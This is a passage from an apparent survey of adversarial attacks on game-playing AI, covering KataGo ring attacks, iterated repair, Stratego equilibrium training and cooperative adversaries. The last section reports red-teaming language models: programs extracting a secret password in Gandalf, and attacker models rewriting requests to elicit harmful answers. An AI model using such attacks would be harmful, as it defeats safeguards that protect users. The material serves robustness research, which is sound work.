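The project page *Early adversarial training* reports that the repaired network from May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. The researchers then fine-tuned the attacker against this network, and the attacker won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still built rings, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

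Tseng and colleagues went on to attack two later networks. The table shows how each ring attacker did against the network it trained to beat:

| KataGo network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search | Attacker's total training (V100 days) | Final stage of fine-tuning (V100 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 2,223 | – |
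| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 3,378 | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 | 293 |

The last column shows the compute needed for the attack by someone who already has the attacker it was fine-tuned from. The December 2023 and May 2024 attackers were both fine-tuned from the May 2023 one. For the May 2024 network, fine-tuning took only 0.7% of the compute that had gone into training KataGo, and the attacker was still improving when the researchers stopped.

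The attackers' win rates rise from May 2023 to May 2024, although KataGo had trained on ring positions for longer each time. The attackers differed too, so the rise doesn't mean that the extra training made KataGo worse. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, the last attacker won 35% of games and the December attacker won 27%, although the last attacker had about a quarter as much fine-tuning. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker had happened to learn a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time.

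Between these two attacks, in February 2024, Wu added positions from the attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. KataGo had needed several hundred million training steps to adapt to the original attack, but it adapted to this one faster. The next attacker won by making the ring larger and more oblong.

### The gift attack

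To look for other weaknesses, Tseng and colleagues started another attacker from an early version of the original one, saved before it had learned to build rings. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, after training with about 6% as much compute as KataGo. (By the same accounting, the original ring attacker used 10%, not the 14% given earlier, because Tseng and colleagues estimate a higher training cost for KataGo.)

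This is the gift attack explained earlier, in which the superko rule keeps KataGo from recapturing. The project page *Positional adversarial training* describes one game in which KataGo first offers two stones at move 206, when the gift does no harm. The attacker later makes an eye nearby, so another gift at move 344 brings a large dead group back to life. KataGo still seems ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and loses.

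KataGo fails the first standard badly against this attack, since a person would not offer the stones. It does better on the third, because the attacker's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. Wu's February 2024 update also covered this attack, and the same attacker then lost all 200 test games against the May network at 512 visits.

Partway through training, the attacker was prolonging 59% of games with long exchanges of captures until they reached the 900-move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood. Tseng and colleagues worried that the attacker could win this way in positions it would lose if play continued. They counted these games as losses, which reduced the share to 22%, and then penalised them more heavily than ordinary losses, which reduced it to zero. Without these changes, the attacker might have had a high win rate in training without learning a useful attack.

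### A person against the repaired program

Pelrine also tried to copy the new attacks against the December 2023 network, again without computer help during the games:

| Attack | KataGo's visits when Pelrine won | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 | Several failed at 256 and 512 visits |
| Narrow ring attack | 512 | More than 20 |
| Large ring attack | 4,096 | 3 |

The narrow attack was hard because KataGo kept detecting the danger. Pelrine finally succeeded with a move that took one of the ring's liberties while threatening to capture a valuable group of stones next to it. The large-ring attack was much easier to learn. A year of training on ring positions had therefore made some attacks difficult for a person, but someone who had studied the right one could still beat KataGo.

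### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues designed the second repair themselves. Instead of relying on hand-written positions, they trained KataGo directly against a series of attackers:

1. Start with the June 2022 KataGo network as the victim and the original ring attacker as its opponent.
2. Freeze the attacker and fine-tune the victim. The victim plays 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate against the attacker levels off.
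3. Freeze the new victim and fine-tune the attacker against it, starting with little victim search and increasing the visits as the attacker improves. Stop when the attacker wins most games at the chosen number of visits or the compute budget runs out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been nine rounds.

The ninth attacker tests the ninth victim, and no later victim trains against it.

The self-play games preserve the victim's ordinary skill. In preliminary tests, the victim learned the defence quickly, without becoming much weaker, when 10% of its training data came from games against the attacker. The victim learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the attacker, so games against the attacker make up 18% of all games but supply about 10% of the data.

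The repair still made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network won 66% of its games against the final victim, which Tseng and colleagues rate 107 Elo points lower. The final victim is still far stronger than any human player, but KataGo's developer has more reason to avoid this loss of strength than researchers whose priority is robustness.

Each victim soon learned to beat the attacker it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games against them. Tseng and colleagues had not planned to keep those games, but the window of stored games was large enough to cover all nine rounds. But the victims rarely won every game, and they remained easy to exploit at 4 visits.

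All nine attackers built rings. The second put a very large group inside the ring, and the fourth to sixth used small groups at the edge of their own territory. The ninth built a diamond of four stones and let the victim surround it. A person could usually stop any of them by capturing the group inside the ring in time, but the network had to learn each variation separately.

The attackers in rounds five to eight were also weaker than the early ones. None trained against a victim using more than 64 visits, because progress had slowed and the compute budget was limited. The victims in those rounds therefore had less to learn from. The weak attackers don't show that the middle victims were robust, because the ninth attacker could beat all of them.

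### How the final victim did

Tseng and colleagues tested the final victim with the ninth attacker and two attackers that had never played the earlier victims:

| Attacker | Starting point | Compute as a share of the victim's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | Eighth attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari | Early attacker that did not build rings | Under 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
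| Stalling | Original ring attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The ninth attacker trained against a victim using at most 512 visits, yet its strategy still worked when the victim used 65,536. The 26% compute figure for this attacker includes the training of all eight earlier attackers. The last round of training alone used 1,005 V100 days, or about 3.6% of the compute used to train the victim. An outsider with only the finished victim would not have those earlier attackers, so the other two tests better show what an outsider could do.

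The atari attacker is named for the many stones it leaves in atari. It also leads the victim to build a ring containing several bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a narrow gap. The joint is normally strong because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the victim can connect through the other half. In a game that *Iterated adversarial training* describes, the attacker waits until the ring has few liberties and then threatens to split the joints. The victim connects them, but each connecting move fills one of the ring's liberties. At move 222 the victim connects when it should capture some of the stones in atari, and the attacker captures the whole ring on the next move.

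The stalling attacker passes on its first few turns. When the attacker plays Black, the victim could win on komi by passing too, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. Changing the setting defeats the attack, though Tseng and colleagues expect that an attacker trained with the changed setting would have found a different ring attack.

The atari and stalling attackers used 600 visits a move, slightly more than the victim in the 512-visit tests, but this doesn't explain their success. Against the 512-visit victim, these two and the gift attacker won 13% to 29% of their games with no search and 55% to 91% with 64 visits.

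The two repairs also seem to have fixed different weaknesses. The ninth attacker, without further training, won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had been trained on ring positions for a year. The attacker trained against that network won only 5% of games against the final victim of the nine rounds.

### What a perfect test score proves

Suppose a repaired program plays 1,000 games against the attacker that used to beat it and loses none. If its true chance of losing a game is q and the games are independent, the chance of seeing no losses is (1 − q)^1000. The largest q that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

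$$(1-q)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.003$$

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the program loses at most about 0.3% of its games to that attacker. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3/n after n games without a loss. The gift attacker lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network, so the limit for that attacker is about 1.5%.

This calculation doesn't apply to the next attacker. KataGo's patch against the passing exploit got the same score, 1,000 wins in 1,000 games. The first ring attacker then won all 1,048 of its games against the same patched program playing without search. More games against the old attacker would have made the 0.3% more precise, but they could not have predicted this defeat. An adaptive attacker's training searches for whatever the repair missed, so it can't be treated as a random opponent from the same group as the old one.

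The result also applies only to the settings tested. The atari attacker won 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so a tester who used only that setting might have called the repair a success. At 512 visits, still well above the superhuman threshold, the same victim lost 81% of its games.

Several new attackers test a repair better than one does, but even several can miss a weakness. If Tseng and colleagues had stopped after the atari and stalling attackers, they could have reported that two independent attacks won no more than 5% of games at 4,096 visits, but the ninth attacker won 59%. A training run that has stopped improving doesn't prove that no weakness remains either, because the original ring attacker made little progress for a few hundred V100 days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

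A useful test report should give each new attacker's starting point, training compute and win rate at several levels of search. Without these details, readers can't tell from a claim that a program "withstood adversarial training" how thoroughly it was tested.

### Cheap repairs and expensive searches

One encouraging reading of these results is that defending against a known attack takes little compute. The nine rounds of victim training took 282 V100 days in total, about 1.3% of the compute used to train the original KataGo network, and single rounds took between 8 and 85 V100 days. The victims kept their earlier defences, and attackers that started separately had trouble beating the final victim when it used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

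Finding the attacks is the hard part. Training the nine attackers took 5,114 V100 days, 18 times as much as training the victims. Even without the ninth attacker, which no victim trained against, the ratio is about 15. The defender needs this compute too, because a victim can't train against an attack until someone has found it.

There are also many possible attacks: the earlier count of liberties and eyes gave 9,000 kinds of ring fight. At about 570 V100 days per attacker, covering them one at a time would take more than 5 million V100 days, over 100 times the compute used for the May 2024 network. The actual total should be much lower, because learning about one ring helps with very similar ones. But the experiments give little reason to think that nine rounds, or even 90, would be enough.

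The nine rounds of repair clearly delayed the attack when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, but brought no visible delay at 256. At 256 visits, the atari attacker was winning over 60% of games after 500 V100 days, sooner than the original attacker had reached this level against the unrepaired network, although the two attackers had different training settings. At 4,096 visits, the atari attacker was still winning only 4% after 1,401 V100 days, by which time the original attacker was beating KataGo in most of its games.

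This protection is more useful if the developer can keep updating the program, and a frozen program that people have downloaded gets no updates. Wu learned about two attacks and had largely stopped them within a few months. If attackers had to start again each time, the defender would have the advantage, because finding an attack takes far more resources than fixing it. But attackers can fine-tune what they already have, as the 293-day attack on the May 2024 network shows.

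On balance, the evidence favours the less optimistic reading. Both repairs had an unusually clear target in a game with fixed rules, but new versions of the same attack still beat them. *Position* (2025) describes a similar cycle in machine learning more generally, where defences are designed against particular attacks and seldom resist others.

Tseng and colleagues suggest improving this kind of training by searching for attacks more efficiently, so that a victim can train against many more of them, or by finding a training method that lets the victim generalise from a few rings to the rest. They also mention defences that keep changing the victim while an attacker is learning its weaknesses, so that the attacker would no longer have the fixed target that all these attacks relied on.

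No one appears to have published an adaptive attack on a KataGo network newer than May 2024, so it isn't clear how far the continued training on ring positions has helped. The release notes in KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an experimental option, added in October 2025, that stores what the program's search has found. If a user steps forward through a game until the search finds a move it had missed, and then steps back, the search is far more likely to find that move from the earlier position. This could help someone studying a game find where a ring became doomed. However, the option doesn't retrain the network, and during a real game no user can step forward to show KataGo the capture.

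### How the loop differs from a league

The nine-round loop resembles a league with exploiters, since both train an agent against opponents that look for its weaknesses. They differ in how many attackers they use and when those attackers appear:

| | Nine-round loop | AlphaStar's league |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the attacks | After KataGo's self-play training | From the start of reinforcement learning |
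| Attackers | One at a time, each continuing from the last | Nine exploiters at once, some of which regularly start afresh |
| Use of old attackers | Only their stored games | Frozen copies that return as opponents when they are hard to beat |

A single line of attackers is likely to keep refining one idea, because once an attacker can win with rings, training gives it little incentive to find anything else. Czempin and Gleave suspected a similar lack of variety in earlier defences, which made a victim robust to one adversary but left it vulnerable to new ones. Their remedy, training the victim against a population of adversaries, made attacks harder to train but did not prevent them.

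The Go experiments suggest that varying an attacker's starting point helps, but not reliably. The gift and atari attackers both started from the same early version of the original attacker. One found a new kind of weakness, while the other returned to rings. Another attacker, which started as a copy of the KataGo network it was trained to beat, made no progress in 50 million training steps. A league would therefore need several kinds of starting point, and some of its exploiters would probably find nothing.

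When the repair begins may also matter. By the time the loop began, KataGo had trained for the equivalent of 21,681 V100 days, and the repair had to change a way of judging groups that had worked in nearly all of its training games. Tseng and colleagues found that their vision transformer became vulnerable to ring attacks early in self-play and showed no sign of recovering. Exploiters trained alongside the main agent could have found the weakness at that stage, but they would also have spent compute on many early mistakes that self-play would have corrected anyway.

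Without building a full league for Go, researchers could split the 5,114 V100 days among several separate lines of attackers and train one victim against all of them. The victim would still depend on its attackers finding each weakness first. Partly for this reason, Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods that train directly towards an equilibrium.

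## Training towards an equilibrium instead of against a league

An equilibrium policy has no weakness for an exploiter to find. One alternative to a league is therefore to change the learning rule so that self-play approaches an equilibrium without a pool of old opponents. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for games with hidden information, and its best-known results come from the board game Stratego.

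### Why self-play circles the equilibrium

Suppose two players, A and B, each show one side of a coin. If both show heads, B pays A 3 points. If both show tails, B pays A 1 point. If the coins differ, A pays B 1 point. In equilibrium, each player shows heads a third of the time. If A shows heads with probability x and B with probability y, A's average payoff is

$$u(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{3} + 6\left(x-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\left(y-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

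Both players start by showing heads 50% of the time and keep making small changes that raise their own payoff. B shows heads too often, so A shows more heads. B responds by showing fewer, which makes heads a bad choice for A, so A cuts back too. A changes x at a rate proportional to y − 1/3, and B changes y at a rate proportional to −(x − 1/3). Under these equations, the players move in a circle around the equilibrium without getting closer to it. If they learn in steps of size η, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + 36η²), so they slowly spiral outwards.

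The average of all the points on the circle is its centre, which is the equilibrium. Fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for solving poker, both rely on this kind of averaging. For each situation a player can face, CFR keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned than the player's actual choices. It then favours the actions with the highest totals. When both players do this, their average strategies converge to an equilibrium.

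CFR usually approaches an equilibrium much faster than fictitious play. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran both for 512 rounds on a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Exploitability was then 0.29 with fictitious play and 0.016 with CFR. However, both methods produce an average of many strategies, while a developer who trains a neural network would rather deploy the final network.

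### A penalty that pulls learning inwards

To make the final policy itself converge, the designer can penalise each player for straying from a reference policy. In the coin game, suppose each player loses c/2 times the squared difference between their probability of heads and a reference of 50%. The players now spiral inwards, provided that their steps are small enough:

$$\eta < \frac{2c}{c^2 + 36}$$

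With c = 3, the step size can be up to 0.13. With c = 0.3, it has to stay below 0.017, so a weaker penalty requires smaller steps.

The spiral ends at a compromise between the equilibrium and the reference. With c = 3, A shows heads 43% of the time and B 30%. One way to remove this error is to make the compromise the new reference and start again:

| Times the reference has moved | A's share of heads | B's share of heads | Average exploitability |
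|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 43.3% | 30.0% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 34.0% | 28.7% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 31.6% | 32.1% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 33.8% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 33.3% | 33.8% | 0.01 |

Each move of the reference cuts the distance to the equilibrium by about 55%. The other way is to keep the reference fixed and gradually weaken the penalty, which also brings the compromise closer to the equilibrium. DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash moves the reference, and a later program, Ataraxos, weakens the penalty.

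### DeepNash and the moving reference

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. The strongest poker programs use search methods that need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. That is manageable in Texas hold'em, where a player can hold 1,326 different hands, but Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*).

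DeepNash therefore learns by self-play without search. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe its training loop in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*:

1. Choose a reference policy ρ for each player and alter the reward. If player i takes action a and the opponent takes action b, player i receives

$$r_i - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\rho_i(a)} + \lambda \log\frac{\pi_{-i}(b)}{\rho_{-i}(b)}$$

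2. Train by self-play on the altered reward until the policy settles.
3. Make that policy the new reference and go back to step 1.

Here r_i is the game's own reward, π_i and π_{−i} are the current policies of the player and the opponent, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play has a similar form, but it was meant to preserve human strategies, and its reference policy stayed fixed.

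DeepMind said in its announcement that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium. The convergence proof covers an idealised version of the training loop, whereas DeepNash approximates each step with a neural network. The trained network still made blunders, so Perolat and colleagues added rules at test time to prevent some of them, for example by removing moves that the network considered very unlikely.

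DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left the site by then, and that its opponents did not know they were playing a program and had no reason to look for repeatable weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it.

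### Ataraxos and the fading penalty

Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos with a reference that never changes: pick a movable piece at random, then pick one of its legal moves at random. The idea comes from an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent, which updates the policy as follows:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{ \sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha D(\pi\,\|\,\rho) \;-\; D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)/\eta \Big\}$$

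Here D is the KL divergence, which AlphaStar's penalty also uses. The first term favours actions with a high estimated value q. The second pulls the policy towards the reference ρ, and the third keeps it close to the current policy π_t, so η acts as the step size. A separate network arranges the pieces before the game and receives a similar bonus for varying its arrangements.

Over roughly 42,000 rounds of training, the weight on the reference falls to about 1/24 of its starting value, and the learning rate falls to 1/20. This fits the rule from the coin game that a weaker penalty requires smaller steps. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play then became too predictable and often easy to exploit. When they weakened it too slowly, the program remained weaker than it could have been.

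Ataraxos also searches during a game. Another network, trained on self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples possible arrangements from this network, plays out 1,000 continuations of 40 moves, and averages the estimated results for each candidate move. It then makes one more update of the kind shown above, for the current decision only. If the policy network and the reference each give two moves equal probability, and the search estimates that one move's win rate is one percentage point higher, that move becomes about 2.5 times as likely as the other.

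Search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, but search without the term that keeps it close to the trained network lowered the rating to 1,733. In the search's continuations, the opponent plays like Ataraxos, so an unrestrained search finds moves that work only against that opponent.

Ataraxos was also far cheaper to train than DeepNash:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
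| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Demonstration games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

In its main test, Ataraxos played 20 games against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The games took place over three weeks so that Niemeijer could prepare between them, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, he knew that the program would not adapt, so he could reuse any weakness he found.

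This was a much better test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous games. Niemeijer had another chance to learn how his opponent played in a similar contest in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. He first lost to the network without search by 26 games to 21, with 3 draws. He then lost to the version with search, which arranged its pieces in the same way, by 31 games to 14, with 5 draws.

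### Neither program faced a trained attacker

Even if the games against Niemeijer were independent, one loss in twenty would be compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 22%. Twenty games is also far fewer than the roughly one million that the attacker needed to learn to capture KataGo's rings.

Neither Stratego paper reports training an attacker against the finished program. Perolat and colleagues call estimating a best response in Stratego intractable. That rules out measuring exploitability exactly, but a trained attacker could still give a lower bound, as in Go. It may be too late to test DeepNash, because when Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match, DeepMind replied that the code no longer worked.

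Ataraxos is easier to test because its training code is public. Someone could train a copy for under $8,000 and then attack it. An attack that used 14% of the victim's training compute, as the ring attack did, would cost about $1,100. The main obstacle would be search, which makes each of Ataraxos's moves about 300 times slower. An attacker could start by attacking the network without search, as the attackers did in Go.

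### Comparing methods by exact exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues did not need a trained attacker because they chose games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The games were Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and nine-cell Hex, a connection game, in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, the usual benchmark. The researchers' program calculates exploitability in about 90 seconds or less.

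The comparison covered seven methods. Three were general-purpose policy gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to better results. All three used self-play, with limited step sizes and a bonus for unpredictable play, which has much the same effect as a penalty for straying from random play.

For each method and game, the researchers tried 50 settings with three random seeds each. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds each, so that a lucky first run could not decide the result. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

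| Method | How it works | Exploitability of its agents |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent | Regularised self-play | Lowest overall, and similar for all three |
| R-NaD | DeepNash's moving reference | Occasionally as low, usually higher |
| NFSP | FSP with neural networks | Occasionally as low, usually higher |
| PSRO | A growing population of best responses | Mostly much higher, but some runs solved one version of Hex |
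| ESCHER | CFR with neural networks | Much higher in every game |

Simple self-play with a strong enough penalty did better than PSRO and FSP, which were designed to prevent the cycles that ordinary self-play produces. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies underrated self-play because they used the wrong settings. The best weights for the bonus were between 0.05 and 0.2, while defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01.

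The result may not hold for every kind of population training. PSRO has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem for each member of the population, so a limit of 10 million steps probably hurts it more than the other algorithms. The researchers tested the original versions of PSRO and NFSP, although dozens of variants exist, and did not test PFSP or a league with exploiters. They had expected policy gradients to win, and four of them also worked on Ataraxos, which uses the same approach. They acknowledge that readers should scrutinise their tuning, and they include the results of all 7,000 runs.

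The better methods still left weaknesses. When the researchers checked their implementation of magnetic mirror descent, its approximate exploitability in one version of Hex was about 0.20 after 10 million steps. Since Hex has no draws, an attacker would win about 60% of games. That is much better than the 97% of games that KataGo lost, but the Hex board had only nine cells.

### What an equilibrium player gives up

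An equilibrium player is safe against every opponent but doesn't take full advantage of bad ones. Against the rock-paper-scissors player from the first section who favours rock, always picking paper earns 0.25 a game and the equilibrium earns 0, but always picking paper loses every game to an opponent who always picks scissors. A player can compromise by picking paper in a fraction k of games and playing the equilibrium otherwise. This earns an average of 0.25k a game against the player who favours rock and loses an average of k a game against the one who always picks scissors, so in this example the potential loss is four times the gain, whatever k is.

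*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a poker agent to adapt in this way. The agent reads a record of all the hands it has played against the current opponent. Its training opponents include strong past versions of itself, other past versions that may have flaws, and hand-written players with typical human faults, such as betting too aggressively.

In Leduc poker, the agent won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand from the flawed players, compared with about 0.5 for an agent trained only in a league of its strongest past versions. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. In Leduc, the agent made similar gains against flawed players it had not met in training. It did no worse against equilibrium players, presumably because their play gave it no reason to deviate.

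These tests used flawed players that never change their strategy. A more dangerous opponent could play badly until the agent adapts, and then exploit the adaptation. Whether adapting is worth that risk depends on the opponents. An agent that plays for money against weak players gives up a lot of winnings by sticking to the equilibrium, but a program that anyone can download and study has more to gain from sticking to it.

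### What carries over to Go

Regularised self-play mainly stops training from circling through strategies, which is less of a problem in Go than in Stratego or poker. In those two games a player has to randomise, and the right probabilities depend on the opponent's, which drives the circling. Go players see the whole board, so an equilibrium player never needs to randomise. A penalty that stops circling also does not directly fix the likely causes of KataGo's weakness, which are the rarity of rings and poor generalisation.

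The penalty could make rare attacks slightly more common in self-play, because it keeps some probability on moves that the policy would otherwise abandon. But a ring attack takes many moves. If it requires twelve, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing in self-play, all twelve appear together in about one in 4 × 10^15 games. KataGo's 2022 network had learned from about 50 million games. Many different sequences can build a ring, but probably not enough to make up for such a large difference.

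The mathematical guarantees offer little help here, because they assume that learning keeps correcting the policy in every situation that matters. Rudolph and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks. In a small game, the learner returns to the same situations repeatedly and can work out precise probabilities, whereas a large game requires it to play well in a vast number of situations it has never visited, and its play there depends on how the network generalises.

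Exact measurements on small boards would not answer the question either. The original attacker did not build rings on boards smaller than 12 by 12, and the exact calculations described above cover boards with nine cells. A trained agent could therefore score perfectly on every Go board small enough to check and still have the ring weakness on larger ones.

Other methods aim at the worst case more directly. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) improves a policy against its worst-case opponent at each update, and proves that the policy's exploitability falls towards zero. In Go, this would require finding a new worst-case opponent after every update, and training just one successful ring attacker took 2,223 V100 GPU-days.

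For hidden-information games with a fast simulator, regularised self-play is a better starting point than a league because it is simple, takes little compute and has better exploitability results so far. In Go, it would still need a source of unusual positions, such as exploiters or hand-written positions containing rings of stones. The two approaches can be combined, as in AlphaStar, where both the exploiters and the main agents trained with a penalty for deviating from a reference policy.

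## Using exploiters in cooperative tasks and with language models

Leagues, trained attackers and equilibrium methods all rely on the score of a zero-sum game, where the adversary's win is the victim's failure. There is no such score when two agents share a reward or when a language model answers a request, so researchers have to decide what counts as a failure and which failures are worth finding.

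### Why adversaries sabotage cooperative tasks

In Go, self-play gives each player a reason to look for the other's weaknesses. In a cooperative task, exposing a partner's weakness lowers both agents' reward, so they learn to avoid exposing it and never repair it. Such agents often work well only with copies of themselves.

The obvious remedy is to train an adversary that earns reward when its partner does badly. But this adversary can simply refuse to help. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage, because the adversary also ruins its own result in the original task. A small game like one of theirs shows the problem. The victim picks a row, the adversary picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell:

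| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimizes the victim's reward always picks E. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore allow only adversaries that are rational for somebody, meaning that their policy is a best response to at least one possible partner:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} U_{\text{victim}}(\pi_{\text{victim}}, \pi_{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_{\text{adv}} \in \text{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'$$

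U is the victim's average reward and BR(π′) is the set of best responses to a partner π′. The adversary must play a best response to some partner, which rules out E because C or D gives a higher reward with any partner. D remains allowed because it is the best response to a partner who picks B. If the victim always picks A, the adversary picks D, and the victim can improve by picking B more often. The victim ends up choosing A and B equally often, which gives it an average reward of 0.5 with any rational partner.

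The restriction has no effect in a zero-sum game, because the policy that most reduces the victim's reward is already a best response to the victim. The attackers trained against KataGo would therefore have met the restriction.

### Rational Policy Gradient

No program can check an adversary against every possible partner, so Rational Policy Gradient enforces the condition indirectly. It adds a training partner for the adversary, called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to score well with the manipulator, in a separate copy of the game, while the manipulator tries to teach it habits that will hurt the victim. Each update has four steps:

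1. Simulate one or more learning steps in which the adversary adapts to the manipulator.
2. Pair the updated adversary with the victim and measure the victim's reward.
3. Adjust the manipulator so that the adversary's learning will lead to a lower reward for the victim.
4. Let the adversary take a real learning step with the manipulator.

The adversary also trains briefly to cooperate with the victim. Otherwise, the manipulator could make the pair fail just by leaving the adversary unprepared to work with anyone else.

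Lauffer and colleagues tried this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. In a small kitchen, a policy trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and only 4.6 with the adversary the method found. The victim had learned to walk around the kitchen clockwise and relied on its partner doing the same. The adversary walked counterclockwise, so the two got in each other's way. Walking counterclockwise works well with a partner who also does it, so a new partner could plausibly cause the same problem. By contrast, agents from two older methods, which reward policies for doing badly together, blocked the plate dispenser so their partner could not finish a dish.

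The method can also train more adaptable agents. In the same kitchen, it produced pairs of policies that scored 240 both with themselves and with each other. The older methods' policies scored 220 and 240 with themselves but at most 2 with each other.

A restricted adversary can still miss a weakness. In a game about collecting matching coins, a self-play agent that scored 0.98 in training scored 0.96 against one such adversary but 0.16 against another. The second adversary was rewarded for the agent's regret, the measure that MAESTRO uses, calculated with another partner's result in place of the best possible one.

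The researchers have no proof that the method converges to rational policies, and their version for training varied pairs took about three times as long as the unrestricted version. Their definition of rationality also allows conventions that no real partner follows, and it excludes clumsy partners, whose mistakes are not a best response to anyone. An agent that works with people will meet many clumsy partners, so it needs separate tests for them.

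### Exploiters that write code

Finding attacks was the computationally demanding part of repairing KataGo, since reinforcement learning mostly improves a strategy by small changes. Language models can make larger changes. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), a language model writes each player's policy as a computer program. The model reads both programs and the result of a match, then rewrites one side's program to do better. It then does the same for the other side, and the cycle repeats. A single rewrite can take a player from driving in circles to following a sine wave, or switch it to a completely different algorithm.

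The simplest version keeps one program per side, so it can get stuck refining one idea. A second version collects programs that differ from those it already has, regardless of how well they play. The third, Quality-Diversity Self-Play, combines the two by keeping any program unlike those it already has, while a program that resembles existing ones must beat the most similar one to replace it. Different strategies therefore don't compete for the same place, which protects an unusual one while the model improves it.

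Dharna and colleagues tested the method in Car Tag, where a pursuer chases an evader. The first and third versions found policies that beat strong human-designed ones. The second test was Gandalf, in which an attacking program tries to make a language model reveal a secret password and the defender can add protective code. The attackers got through all six increasingly strong levels of defence, and the method then wrote patches for the weaknesses it had found. The repeated repairs of KataGo are a reason not to trust such patches until someone has attacked them again.

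Gandalf has an unusually clear score, because the attacker either has the password or doesn't. Most failures of a language model need a judge.

### Attackers, defenders and judges

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one language model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a request and rewrites it to make it harder to handle correctly. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate model, WildGuard, then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. If each part of the reward counts for one point, the defender's score is:

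| Request | Defender refuses | Gives a harmless answer | Gives a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The attacker's score is the negative of this. Half the original requests are harmless, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a bonus for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

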